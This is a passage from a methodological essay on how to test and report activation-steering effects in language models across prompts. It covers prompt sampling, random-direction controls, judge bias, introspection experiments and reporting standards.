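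| Deliberately varied | By hand, to make the prompts differ in ways that matter | That the effect survives those differences, and some idea of what causes it |
| Worst-case | By searching for failures | That steering can fail, and how badly |

Only random or stratified selection supports a claim about how common an effect is. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that an analysis can treat test items as a sample even if they weren't drawn purely at random, as long as the researcher could have chosen others and wants the conclusion to apply to those too. The result is still biased if the experimenter happened to choose prompts that suit the steering vector.

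There is a serious case for choosing varied prompts by hand. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) wants to know whether the chosen stimuli have an effect for the reason the researcher proposes, and he considers five to ten well-chosen stimuli more than enough for this in many situations. Other methodologists, such as Judd and his colleagues, have called for dozens or even hundreds of stimuli so that the average effect holds for untested ones, which Simonsohn thinks is the wrong aim. Wells and Windschitl had already warned, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, that with too narrow a set of stimuli, the results may not generalize and the researcher may not be measuring the intended thing.

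Simonsohn discusses a study of when people think it is acceptable to reveal someone's secret. Participants read 20 pairs of stories in which a person did something either intentionally or unintentionally. On average, they were more willing to reveal intentional acts, but only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant effect on their own. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that participants wanted to get him help, a motive unrelated to punishing a transgression.

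A steering vector for conciseness might make the model say the same things in fewer words, or it might only make the model stop early. Either effect would shorten the answer to "Why is the sky blue?", but a request for five numbered steps can distinguish them, because a concise answer has five short steps and a truncated one is missing the last few. A few prompts like that reveal more about the vector's effect than 50 general questions would, but an operator can't use them to estimate how many users will get worse answers.

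*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), by Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, argues that psychologists usually choose stimuli unsystematically and without documenting how. The same is at least as true of prompts in steering tests. The paper proposes a procedure called Mix-and-Match, which draws stimuli from strata systematically and reproducibly. It comes with a form on which researchers disclose how they designed the study.

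An experimenter can also search for the prompts where steering works worst. Finding a failure after trying hundreds of hostile prompts proves that steering can fail, but doesn't give a failure rate. Random sampling is inefficient for finding such cases, since 100 random prompts have a 37% chance of including none of the worst 1% of the population. Maia Polo and colleagues likewise found that estimating a model's performance on its very worst or best prompt templates usually takes more evaluations than estimating the median. If both a random test and a search are feasible, it makes sense to do the search second and keep its results out of the average.

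### Paraphrases from one model

The easiest way to get 40 prompts is to write four questions and have a language model reword each one ten times, but the effective number of prompts may be close to four.

Model-written rewordings also vary less than people's own. *Say It Another Way* (2025) had ChatGPT and DeepSeek reword the same items. Asked to use African American English, DeepSeek changed 22% of the tokens and ChatGPT only 5%. An experimenter who used only ChatGPT might conclude that dialect hardly matters, when in fact the prompts had hardly changed. Larger edits brought more errors, though, and DeepSeek's rewordings were less often valid overall. When the models were asked to switch between active and passive voice, only about 33% of ChatGPT's rewordings and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid, so somebody has to check them.

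Using a second model to write prompts helps, but perhaps less than you would hope. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that text from language models was less diverse than human text, and that different models had similar scores for diversity of meaning. However, the study measured responses, not prompts, and two models with equal scores could still write different things. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) found that when language models wrote new versions of two reading tests, the questions were often valid but were easier for models than the questions people had written.

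Faghih and colleagues reword prompts more carefully than most. They ask GPT-4.1-mini for specific changes, such as reordered clauses or a casual tone, and keep a rewording only if other models judge that it means the same. Human annotators agreed with this check on 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. But Faghih and colleagues say that their wordings aren't a sample of how real users phrase things. In one of their experiments, Maia Polo and colleagues generated 10,000 variants of a prompt with ChatGPT and removed similar ones until 100 were left. This makes the set more varied but unlike a random sample of user requests, because an odd wording that hardly anyone would use counts as much as an ordinary one.

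### Prompts where steering should do nothing

A test should also include requests whose answers the vector should not change, such as "Copy this paragraph word for word" for a conciseness vector. These prompts should be scored separately because success on them means no change. If the vector correctly had no effect on 20 such prompts, pooling them with 40 prompts whose average effect is +2 would lower the average to +1.3 and make the vector look weaker. For this set, the share of answers that changed is a more useful summary than an average.

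Yang and colleagues follow this principle in SteerScope. They score the target concept on general instructions and use separate prompt sets to test knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attempts to bypass the model's safety training. In each test, they compare the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts.

Prompts on which steering has little room to help belong in the main test if the claim covers them. For example, if users often ask questions that already get short answers, a claim about conciseness covers those questions.

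### A real design with 30 prompts per behaviour

A week-long project from early 2025, described on the Alignment Forum, is a good example of how to vary prompts in a small study. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a description such as "be funny", finds related features inside the model, and sets their strengths automatically. The project covered ten behaviours on two Llama models, with 30 prompts for each behaviour. Twenty were general prompts about everyday knowledge, creative writing, technical topics, personal advice and current events. The other ten were specific to the behaviour: five fit it and five went against it. A language model scored each answer for the behaviour and for coherence, and the author compared Auto Steer with an unsteered control, with asking the model for the behaviour, and with two other methods.

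The resisting prompts are the best part of the design because they include the requests on which steering is most likely to fail, which informal tests usually leave out. The general prompts cover enough topics that a vector can't succeed by working on only one. Because Auto Steer selects features and strengths automatically, the author had no reason to tune it on the test prompts.

The main gap is that the 30 prompts were apparently not drawn at random from any list, so their average doesn't estimate the effect for a known population. A third of the prompts are specific to the behaviour and a sixth resist it, and nobody knows whether real requests have a similar mix. Five resisting prompts per behaviour are also too few to measure well how one behaviour holds up against resistance. Pooling the ten behaviours would give 50 such prompts, enough to compare usefully with the rest, but the write-up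 draws conclusions about methods and models, not types of prompt. The author calls the numbers directional and says the choice of behaviours was arbitrary.

A larger study of the same tool solved some of these problems but introduced others. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 behaviours on 171 exam questions from MMLU, three drawn at random from each of its 57 subjects. Exam questions have known answers, so the study could measure accuracy, which Auto Steer lowered from 64.1% to 46.3% on the smaller Llama model. But exam questions also determine the tone of the answer. Without steering, both models scored about 1 out of 5 for humour and 4.9 for sounding professional, which left almost no room for steering to raise the professional score. The questions were chosen to vary by subject, but baseline behaviour probably matters more for steering, and none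 of them is an everyday request. For a claim about practical use, carefully chosen everyday requests can be a better test than a random sample of exam questions.

### A worked example with 40 prompts

Suppose a company wants to test whether a steering vector makes its assistant's answers more concise without leaving out anything users asked for. The claim covers single English requests from the company's users. The candidate prompts are a month of logged requests with personal details removed. The extraction prompts came from a public dataset, so the experimenter removes any logged requests that closely match them.

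The experimenter divides the list into four groups, based on what is likely to limit the effect:

| Group | Example | Share of requests | Why the effect may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open explanation | Why do leaves change colour? | 50% | The usual answer is long, so there is plenty to cut |
| Quick fact | What is the boiling point of ethanol? | 30% | The usual answer is already short |
| Request for detail | Explain in depth how a mortgage works | 10% | The user asks for the opposite |
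| Fixed format | Write a soup recipe with numbered steps | 10% | The format sets a minimum length |

The experimenter first draws five prompts from each group for tuning, 20 in all, and uses them to choose the layer and strength. The experimenter then removes near-copies of the tuning prompts, shuffles the remaining prompts in each group with a recorded seed, and takes the first ten from each, for a total of 40 test prompts. Another 20 prompts, such as requests to copy a paragraph or to answer with a single letter, form the separate set on which steering should change nothing.

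For each test prompt, the experimenter generates five answers with steering and five without, or 400 answers in total. A grader who doesn't know which answers are steered scores each one for conciseness from 0 to 10 and checks it against a list of points that a complete answer needs. Without this check, a vector that cuts answers off after one sentence would score very well. The experimenter writes the lists before generating any answers.

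Drawing in proportion to the shares would have given the groups 20, 12, 4 and 4 prompts. With four prompts, the 95% confidence interval for a group's average extends 1.59 standard deviations either way, compared with 0.72 for ten. Equal groups are therefore better for finding out whether steering works when the user asks for detail. The disadvantage is that a plain average of the 40 effects would give requests for detail two and a half times the weight they have in real use. To estimate the effect for users, the experimenter weights each group's average $\bar d_g$ by its share of requests $W_g$:

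$$\bar d = \sum_g W_g\,\bar d_g, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_g \frac{W_g^2\, s_g^2}{10}}$$

Here $s_g$ is the standard deviation of the effects in group $g$. If $s_g$ is the same in every group, the 40 prompts estimate this average about as precisely as 28 proportionally drawn prompts would ($10/0.36$, where 0.36 is the sum of the squared shares). That is a little short of the 34 needed to detect an average effect half as large as the standard deviation. Proportional groups would have been better for estimating only the overall average.

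### With only three to five prompts

With so few prompts, it is better to choose varied ones than to draw them at random from the whole list. If a fifth of requests resist the behaviour, three random prompts will include none of them 51% of the time. A better set of three has one ordinary request, one that asks for the opposite of the behaviour, and one with a very different topic or format. With five, the experimenter can add a second ordinary request and a prompt on which nothing should change, and count the result of that last prompt separately.

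The experimenter shouldn't write these prompts with the vector in mind. Collecting ten candidates of each type from logs or a public dataset and picking one of each at random takes only a few minutes. The experimenter should tune the settings on other prompts, or take them from published work if there is no time for tuning. About ten answers per prompt, with and without steering, will make it fairly clear whether each effect is real.

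The 37% lower bound for a 3/3 result doesn't apply to these prompts because they aren't a random sample of the population. Three successes show that steering can work on an ordinary request, against an opposing instruction and in an unfamiliar format, which is more than three similar prompts could show. A failure on the prompt that asks for the opposite suggests including more prompts of that kind in a larger test.

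## What can replication across prompts not rule out?

Replication across prompts, however many and well chosen, can show that a steering effect recurs, but it can't rule out that the experimenter has misdescribed the effect. A score can rise on every prompt because any disturbance of that size would raise it, or because the grader makes the same mistake each time. Even if the gain is real, the answers may have become worse in other ways, the vector may be changing something other than what its name suggests, or the effect may occur only in the model tested.

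### The random-direction control

Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs its computation, and the disturbance alone can raise a score. Suppose a model choosing between a patient and an impatient answer picks the impatient one with a probability of 5%. The disturbance tends to push that probability towards 50%, so it rises on nearly every question where the model was confident in the patient answer. An experimenter could replicate this "impatience effect" on 500 questions even if the vector had nothing to do with impatience.

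The random-direction control repeats the intervention with a random vector in place of the steering vector. The experimenter draws each of the vector's 4,096 entries from a normal distribution, then rescales the vector to the length of the steering vector multiplied by the steering strength. The layer, token positions, prompts and sampling settings stay the same. In a space with this many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector (the cosine similarity is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016), so it contains almost none of it.

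As with the steering effect itself, the comparison belongs within each prompt. Let $d_i$ be the effect of the steering vector on prompt $i$, and $r_{ij}$ the effect of random direction $j$ on the same prompt. With $K$ random directions, the part of the effect that depends on the direction is

$$c_i = d_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_{ij}$$

The unsteered score is in both terms and cancels out. It is still worth generating unsteered answers, because they show whether the random directions do anything at all. Here is an invented example for the candour vector:

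| Prompt | Steering vector | Random 1 | Random 2 | Random 3 | Steering minus random average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| B | +1.5 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +1.5 | 0 |
| C | +2.0 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +2.3 | −0.2 |

Only prompt A gives any reason to think that the direction matters, because the random directions did just as well as the steering direction on B and slightly better on C. An informal report would still give the result as 3/3, since steering improved the results on all three prompts.

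Comparing the steering vector with one random direction isn't enough, because that direction might have an unusual effect. With $K$ random directions, a steering vector that was no different from them would still have the best average effect with probability $1/(K+1)$. This is 25% with three random directions and 5% with 19. More prompts don't change these figures, since each direction counts only once. If the average effects of random directions have a standard deviation of $\omega$, the comparison also has an error variance of $\omega^2/K$ that more prompts don't reduce. Drawing new random directions for every prompt avoids this limit and gives a better estimate of the average random effect, but it leaves no single random direction to rank the steering vector against.

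The study of figurative language is a good example of this control. For each combination of model, language and figure of speech, Liu and colleagues steered with three random directions and averaged the results. These are the rates at which the intended figure of speech appeared when the vector came from the same language as the captions, averaged here over the six languages:

| Model | Unsteered | Random directions | Steering vector |
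|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4% | 8.6% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 19.0% | 19.2% | 26.0% |

The steering vectors gave a higher rate than both the random directions and the unsteered model in all 24 combinations of model and language. Random directions hardly changed the rate on average, so an arbitrary disturbance can't explain the overall gain, but it may explain more of the gain in single cases. For Llama in Chinese, the rate was 7.8% without steering, 9.1% with random directions and 10.2% with the steering vector, so random directions produced over half of the 2.4-point gain.

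Splitting the 24 averages by figure of speech gives 88 combinations, and steering significantly raised the rate over the unsteered model in 61 of them. That count doesn't compare steering with the random directions, though the test behind it could. The test is McNemar's, which is the sign test applied to yes-or-no scores. If 60 captions got a metaphor only with steering and 20 got one only with a random direction, that split would be very unlikely if the two were equally effective.

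However, vectors of equal length don't always disturb the model equally. When Liu and colleagues raised the steering strength from 1 to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, the metaphor vector made 11% of the scored English outputs incoherent and the sarcasm vector 72%, although both had the same length. A random direction may disturb the model less than a steering vector does, because the model may be less sensitive to it. If the steering vector has a larger effect than random directions, its direction matters, but that could be only because the model is easily disrupted in that direction. For a stricter control, the experimenter can take the activation differences from the extraction data, reverse the sign of a random half before averaging, and rescale the result. The new vector is built from the same kind of differences but no longer points consistently towards the behaviour.

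### Better scores and worse answers

A vector can pass the random-direction control and still make the answers worse. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from other languages raised the rate of the intended figure of speech from 8.5% to 20.0% across 51,000 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs. The share of outputs that the judge rated low in coherence, meaning hard to follow or badly off the task, rose more, from 1.5% to 20.9%.

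Most of the incoherent outputs didn't contain the figure of speech. Of every 100 steered outputs, about 20 were figurative, and about 2 of those were incoherent, since 17.9% of all steered outputs were both figurative and reasonably coherent. About 19 of the other 80 were incoherent. An experimenter who checked quality by reading only the figurative outputs would find a problem in about one in ten and miss the rate of nearly one in four among the rest.

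Liu and colleagues also tested the metaphor vector at different steering strengths, using 100 English captions. Without steering, 35% of outputs contained a metaphor. At strength 1, 65% did, and none had low coherence. At strength 2, the rate was still 45.5%, but 70% of the outputs with a coherence score were incoherent. The 45.5% is also based on only the 77 outputs for which the judge returned a valid verdict, 35 of which contained a metaphor. If none of the other 23 did, the true rate was 35%, the same as without steering.

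A multiple-choice test can miss this kind of damage because it only looks at the model's next token. Suppose steering gives the model a 0.5% chance of losing the thread at each token it writes. A test that reads one answer letter would fail one time in 200, which nobody would notice. An answer of 200 tokens would go wrong at some point with probability

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$$

Assuming a constant risk is crude, but a 200-token answer does have more chances to go wrong than a one-token answer. A model can therefore stay accurate on exam questions while its written answers become much worse, and this can happen on every prompt in the test. Showing that steering leaves a model's abilities intact requires scoring some written answers, as SteerScope does separately for relevance and fluency.

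### Errors that the judge repeats

Most free-text experiments use one language model to grade every answer. If that judge has a bias that favours steered text, the measured effect on each prompt is

$$\hat d_i = d_i + b + e_i$$

where $d_i$ is the true effect, $b$ the bias and $e_i$ the noise. Averaging over more prompts shrinks the noise but leaves $b$ untouched, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. Imagine a candour vector whose only effect is to make the model begin each answer with "Honestly", and a judge that gives an extra point for that word. The score rises on 100 prompts out of 100. The sign test, the t-test and the lower bound on the share that improve would all look excellent.

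The random-direction control doesn't help here, because random directions don't add the word that makes the judge misgrade the answer. Grading each answer several times doesn't help either, because it only averages out the judge's random errors.

Not every error by the judge causes this problem. For a yes-or-no score, let $p$ be the true share of outputs with the behaviour, $h$ the share of those that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of other outputs in which it wrongly sees the behaviour. The measured rate is

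$$\hat p = f + (h - f)\,p$$

If the judge's hit rate $h$ and false-positive rate $f$ are the same with and without steering, the measured gain is $(h - f)$ times the true gain, so judge errors can shrink an effect but can't create one. If steering raises $f$ from 2% to 12% and changes nothing else, the measured gain can be as large as 10 percentage points even though the behavior is no more common.

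Liu and colleagues had a person label 800 English and Chinese outputs from Qwen3-8B without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed on 93.5% of them. Their results imply that the person found the intended figure of speech in 228 outputs, and that the judge detected it in 188 of these and wrongly reported it in 12 others. So $h$ is about 82% and $f$ is about 2%. If these rates also applied without steering, the true gain would be about a quarter larger than the measured one.

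The judge's error rates may not apply to unsteered text, because the audited outputs were apparently all steered. The judge marked 25% of them as containing a figure of speech, which matches its rate for steered text in those two languages, while its rate for unsteered text was about 12%. The audit still rules out the most worrying error, that false alarms produced the gain of 12 or 13 points, because the judge wrongly reported a figure of speech in only about 2% of the steered outputs that lacked one. For there to be no real gain, the judge would have to miss more than half of the figures of speech in unsteered text but fewer than one in five in steered text. That is possible, since steered metaphors could be more blatant, but the difference would be surprisingly large. Labelling 100 unsteered outputs by hand would settle the question.

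The check covers one model, one annotator and two of the six languages. A second judge would help, preferably from a different company, since models with similar training may share a bias. It is also better if the judge had no part in making the vector. In one of the study's pilots, the model that judged the outputs had also written the metaphors used to compute the vector, so an unusual criterion for what counts as a metaphor could have affected both the vector and the judgments.

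### What the vector stands for

Even a real, harmless effect that recurs on every prompt doesn't establish what the vector represents. Researchers usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a direction in the model's activations stands for a concept, that adding more of the direction strengthens the concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. This assumption makes it natural to give a vector a name such as "candour" after a successful test.

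Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed vectors that break these rules. He trained a single direction $v$ that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing in a negative tone. The task depends only on the steering strength, which takes four values $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ produces only the first behaviour, adding $\alpha_2 v$ produces only the second, and so on. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task.

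Hewitt made these vectors with gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that also trains language models. It adjusts the vector to make the desired answers more likely, while a penalty limits how much the model's output probabilities change.

A cross-prompt test at a fixed strength is evidence about the vector at that strength. Suppose two experimenters received the first vector without knowing where it came from, and each tested it at a different strength. Each could find a consistent effect across prompts and name the vector after it, and the two names would be unrelated. Such a test also doesn't show that half the strength gives half the effect, or that the vector can be safely combined with another one. Checking whether the effect is proportional to strength takes little extra work, since the test can be repeated at a few other strengths on some of the same prompts.

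The demonstration doesn't show how often ordinary steering vectors behave like this. With thousands of numbers to adjust, an optimiser has a lot of freedom to find a direction that later layers treat differently at different lengths. Averaging activation differences doesn't search for such a direction, so a contrastive vector would behave this way only by accident. Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, that trained vectors usually steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely. This is a fair challenge to a general theory of how models represent concepts, but less of a reason to distrust a particular contrastive vector. He also accepts that some directions may be linear.

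Liu and colleagues' small English and Chinese test gives more direct evidence that ordinary contrastive vectors can be misnamed. They compared steering with the averaged vector for the intended figure of speech against steering with averaged vectors for other figures. The intended figure appeared in 16.1% of outputs without steering, 25.3% with the right vector and 22.8% with the wrong one, so the wrong vector gave nearly three quarters of the gain. In Llama and Ministral the two were practically equal. Across 32 combinations of model, language and figure of speech, the right vector did better in 17 and worse in 10. Even if the combinations were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

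A "metaphor vector" in this study may therefore be largely a vector for figurative or expressive writing. A random-direction control can't test for this, because a random direction is unrelated to both metaphor and expressive writing. The test needs a control vector with a related but different meaning, such as a vector for bluntness or informal language when testing a candour vector.

Changing the extraction data is another way to find out what a vector contains. Liu and colleagues replaced the photo captions with literal sentences from the same sources as the figurative ones, then tested the new vectors on sentences from Wikipedia. The average gain for metaphor in Qwen3-8B fell from +5.8 points to −1.8, while the gain for irony rose from +2.3 to +13.5. The choice of literal sentences for contrast clearly affects what the vectors do.

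A pilot with English and Chinese metaphors gave a more favourable result. It made a vector for each language from 50 pairs of sentences that had nearly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally", so the vectors can't rely on a difference in subject matter. The English vector raised the metaphor rate on English captions from 30% to 76%, compared with 66% for the vector made with captions. Metaphor, or at least vivid phrasing, therefore seems to be part of what the vector adds. The two tests used different extraction data and test prompts, which may be why their results differ.

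### One model is one case

The figurative-language results also differ between models in ways that couldn't have been predicted by testing prompts on only one model. Bengali vectors hardly worked on Bengali captions in Qwen3-8B, but in Ministral they produced a gain of 12.3 points, the largest for any language's vectors on its own captions. English vectors on English captions produced a gain of 11.7 points in Qwen3-8B but only 1.9 in Ministral, the smallest of the six languages. Each result comes from about 500 captions per figure of speech, so a shortage of prompts doesn't explain the differences.

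For a claim about language models in general, each model is one observation. Steering raised the average rate in all four models, so the earlier formula for unanimous results gives a lower bound of $0.05^{1/4}$, or 47%, on the share of models in which it does so. That bound is too high, because two of the models are from the same family and the four were not a random sample. Replication in a new model also tests the method for making the vector rather than the vector itself, because each model has a different activation space and needs a new vector.

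Research on concept injection shows how much an interpretation can depend on the model. Jack Lindsey introduced the method in late 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an application of activation steering. The experimenter steers the model with the vector for a concept, then asks it about its own mental state, for example whether it notices an injected thought. A correct answer might mean that the model has some access to its internal states, but according to the paper, this ability is unreliable and depends on the context.

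Suppose a model is asked whether it detects an injected concept, and it outputs "yes" for all 50 concepts tested. It may have detected them, or the injection may make it more likely to output "yes" to any question. *Introspection or entropy* tests the second explanation by injecting concepts while asking unrelated factual questions and checking whether the score for "yes" rises there too. This works like a random-direction control, but changes the question instead of the vector. The post concludes that current open models don't meet its criteria for introspection.

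Changing the wording of the question can also help separate explanations. According to *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, an open model asked plainly whether it detects an injection almost always answers no, although the injection makes yes very slightly more likely. Adding information about introspection to the prompt makes this shift much larger, but wrong or vague information has a similar effect, and so does poetic text about resonance and echoes. The effect holds across several wordings, but it probably doesn't depend on the model learning from the prompt how to inspect itself. If it did, accurate information should help more than wrong information. The extra text may work by making "yes" seem like an acceptable reply.

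In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research and reran existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. One factor he examines is that models may deny having mental states because of how they see themselves as AI systems. A model with a strong habit of denial would say no whether or not it had detected anything, so two models could detect the same things and still give opposite answers. Testing either model on more prompts would confirm its habit without showing what it can detect.

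Shiller doesn't claim to have settled the question, partly because the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine in this way. He argues that because open models can produce similar results without introspection, those developers must now show that their own models are different. The same standard is reasonable for an ordinary steering vector. If random directions, a related vector or a lenient judge can produce the effect in one model, anyone who reports it in another model should rule out those explanations there before assuming that the vector's name describes what it does.

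## How should a cross-prompt result be reported?

There is no accepted standard for reporting steering results. A good report includes the claim, every prompt the experimenter tried, anything they tuned and the prompts they tuned it on, and the score on each prompt with and without steering. It also includes the average effect, with an interval calculated over prompts, and the number of prompts on which steering made the score worse. For a test with three prompts, all of this fits in a short paragraph.

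### What existing guidance covers

Steering is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write that the field still has no widely accepted and consistently enforced way of checking experiments. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, finds no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation generalizes. Yang and colleagues call existing evaluations of steering fragmented. Experimenters therefore have to combine general advice on testing language models with a few proposals made for steering.

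Much of the general advice comes from Miller, who recommends reporting each score with its standard error in parentheses below it, along with the number of questions and, if the questions come in groups, the number of groups. To compare two models, he subtracts their scores question by question and reports the average difference with its standard error, a 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. In his invented example, one model beats another by 2.5 percentage points on a mathematics test, with a standard error of 0.7, an interval of 1.2 to 3.8 and a correlation of 0.50. A steering test fits this format if you treat the steered and unsteered versions as the two models.

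Bowyer and colleagues assumed that results need error bars and asked which kind to use. Besides the Wilson and Bayesian intervals for simple counts, they tested methods for grouped questions. In small simulated tests, intervals from clustered standard errors missed the true value too often, and only a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable at every sample size. They simulated right-or-wrong scores, so their advice applies more directly to the share of prompts that improved than to an average gain on a ten-point scale.

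A report should include the number of groups the prompts came from, because this can greatly affect how much the result varies. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. A model's score on 100 problems varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The usual 95% interval had almost the same width in both cases, so it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% of the time with 10. Qiu recommends widening the interval to match the effective number of problems, which follows from the earlier formula for prompts in groups. With 10 problems per template and a correlation of 0.74 between problems from the same template, this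 made the interval about 2.8 times as wide, and it contained the true score 93% of the time. The correlation should be estimated from other data, such as a pilot with at least 15 templates, because a test with few groups contains too little information to estimate it.

Conference rules are looser. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist that authors submit with their papers. Under this checklist, authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. The checklist's examples of variation include the train/test split and the overall run, but not the choice of prompts. An experimenter could therefore comply by repeating a test on the same three prompts with several random seeds and adding error bars.

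*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), which includes the same checklist, answers the question about error bars by citing the mean and standard deviation across pairs of prompts. The standard deviation measures how much the results vary, while the standard error measures how precisely the average is known. With 40 prompts, the standard deviation is more than six times the standard error, so readers need to know which one a paper reports and how many prompts it used.

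### Proposals made for steering

*FaithSteer-BENCH* comes closest to a complete procedure. The experimenter chooses the steering strength once, on separate calibration data, and keeps it fixed. The method must then produce the intended behaviour, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep working under prompt changes such as added role-play instructions or Base64 encoding (a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits). The benchmark reports changes relative to the unsteered model and their variance across questions, but its list of metrics doesn't include an uncertainty interval for the average.

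Readers can sometimes reconstruct a confidence interval from the published figures. On the hallucination questions, contrastive activation addition raised the average probability of the target answer in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.59 to 0.78, with a variance of 0.04. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 questions. If so, the 95% interval for the gain of 0.19 is about 0.13 to 0.25. This calculation treats 0.04 as the variance of the change in probability, but the paper also defines the variance as that of right-or-wrong results. Only the first definition fits the published figures, because the unsteered model has a variance of 0.00 at an accuracy of 58%, where right-or-wrong results would have a variance of 0.24. If a report includes the score for every prompt, readers can calculate the interval directly.

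The benchmark's measure of robustness doesn't separate the effect of steering from what the model already does. It divides the steered model's probability of giving the target answer on altered prompts by its probability on normal ones. For refusal in Llama-2-13B-Chat, this ratio averaged 0.949 over the alterations and was lowest for Base64, at 0.640, where the probability fell from 0.75 to 0.48. The unsteered model scored 0.67 on normal prompts, so steering had added only 0.08 there, and the ratio of 0.640 doesn't mean that almost two thirds of that effect survived. To show how much of the effect survives, the experimenter has to measure the unsteered model on the altered prompts too.

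*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) offers a good way to report benefits and side effects together. It compares methods by how strongly their answers show a trait at a coherence score of 80, so a method can't rank higher by making the trait stronger but the text less coherent.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show that a report also has to state which prompts the experimenter steered. They gave a small Llama model a premise and a statement, and asked whether the statement followed from the premise or contradicted it. The model almost always answered that it followed. When they added a steering vector only on questions where the correct answer was "contradiction", accuracy on those questions rose from zero to 100%, with no side effects on the others. When they applied the same vector to questions where the statement did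 follow, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector mostly pushed the model towards answering "contradiction".

A side-effect test on trivia questions would have missed this, since "contradiction" is never an answer to them. Yuan and Vlachos therefore recommend testing on questions the model already gets right, drawn from the same domain and with the same possible answers. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, they classify the vector as a genuine repair of the model's reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong, since the test rules out only one alternative explanation.

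### A minimum report

The table combines this guidance with what the experiments on steering imply. Its last column separates published recommendations from inferences.

| Part of the report | What to include | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour, the model and the prompt population | Inference, since claims about steering often cover more than the prompts tested |
| Prompts | Every prompt tried, how the experimenter chose it, and any that they dropped | Lan and colleagues recommend random or full sets of data and reporting negative cases; the complete list is an inference |
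| Tuning | The final settings, how many the experimenter tried, and on which prompts | *FaithSteer-BENCH* separates calibration from testing; the number tried is an inference |
| Answers | How many per prompt, with which sampling settings and grader | Miller covers repeated answers; the rest is an inference |
| Scores | The steered and unsteered average for each prompt | Inference from Miller's paired comparisons |
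| Average effect | The mean, standard deviation and interval over prompts, with the number of prompts and independent groups | Miller, Bowyer and colleagues and Qiu |
| Counts | How many prompts improved, stayed the same and got worse | Inference from the frequency of reversals |
| Worst case | The prompt with the worst effect, and its size | *FaithSteer-BENCH* reports the worst condition; the worst prompt is an inference |
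| Controls and side effects | Random directions, coherence, relevance, and prompts that steering should leave alone | Yang and colleagues and Yuan and Vlachos |

The scores for each prompt are the most useful part of the report, because readers can calculate the mean, the interval and the counts from them. A spreadsheet with one row per prompt is enough. The model's full answers are worth sharing too, since readers may disagree with the grader.

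The report should define "unchanged". When a score is the average of five answers rated on a ten-point scale, an exact tie is partly luck, and a difference of 0.2 points may be too. The experimenter can count only exact ties as unchanged or set a margin before seeing the results. Changing the margin afterward could reclassify small losses as "unchanged".

New answers to the worst prompt will usually show a smaller loss because of regression to the mean. If the loss is 3 points in the main test and 2.2 points on the new answers, the report should give both figures but keep the original in the average.

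The report should also state what is missing. If the experimenter didn't test any random directions, the report should say "We did not run a random-direction control" so that readers know which explanation remains open. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that every interpretability study declare its task, report its uncertainty and test its result against an explicit null, meaning what you would see if the proposed explanation were wrong. For steering, the effect of random directions is one such null.

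### Rewriting "improved on 3/3 prompts"

Suppose someone tries a conciseness vector on three requests and reports that it "improved on 3/3 prompts". If they chose the requests and the settings before seeing any steered answers to those requests, an accurate sentence for this pilot would be:

> We ran an exploratory test on three hand-picked requests, with all settings fixed beforehand. Steering raised average conciseness on each request, by 0.4, 1.0 and 1.8 points out of 10. For each request, we compared ten answers with steering to ten without. We have not tested other prompts.

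Readers can see from the three gains that the effect varied from small to fairly large, and from "hand-picked" that they can't use the result to estimate how often steering works. An experimenter who had drawn the requests at random from a list could name the list and add that steering might improve as few as 37% of the requests on it.

Now suppose the experimenter used the same three requests to search for good settings. The sentence has to describe the search:

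> We tried 12 combinations of layer and strength on three requests and found two that raised average conciseness on all three; we have not yet tested either on new prompts.

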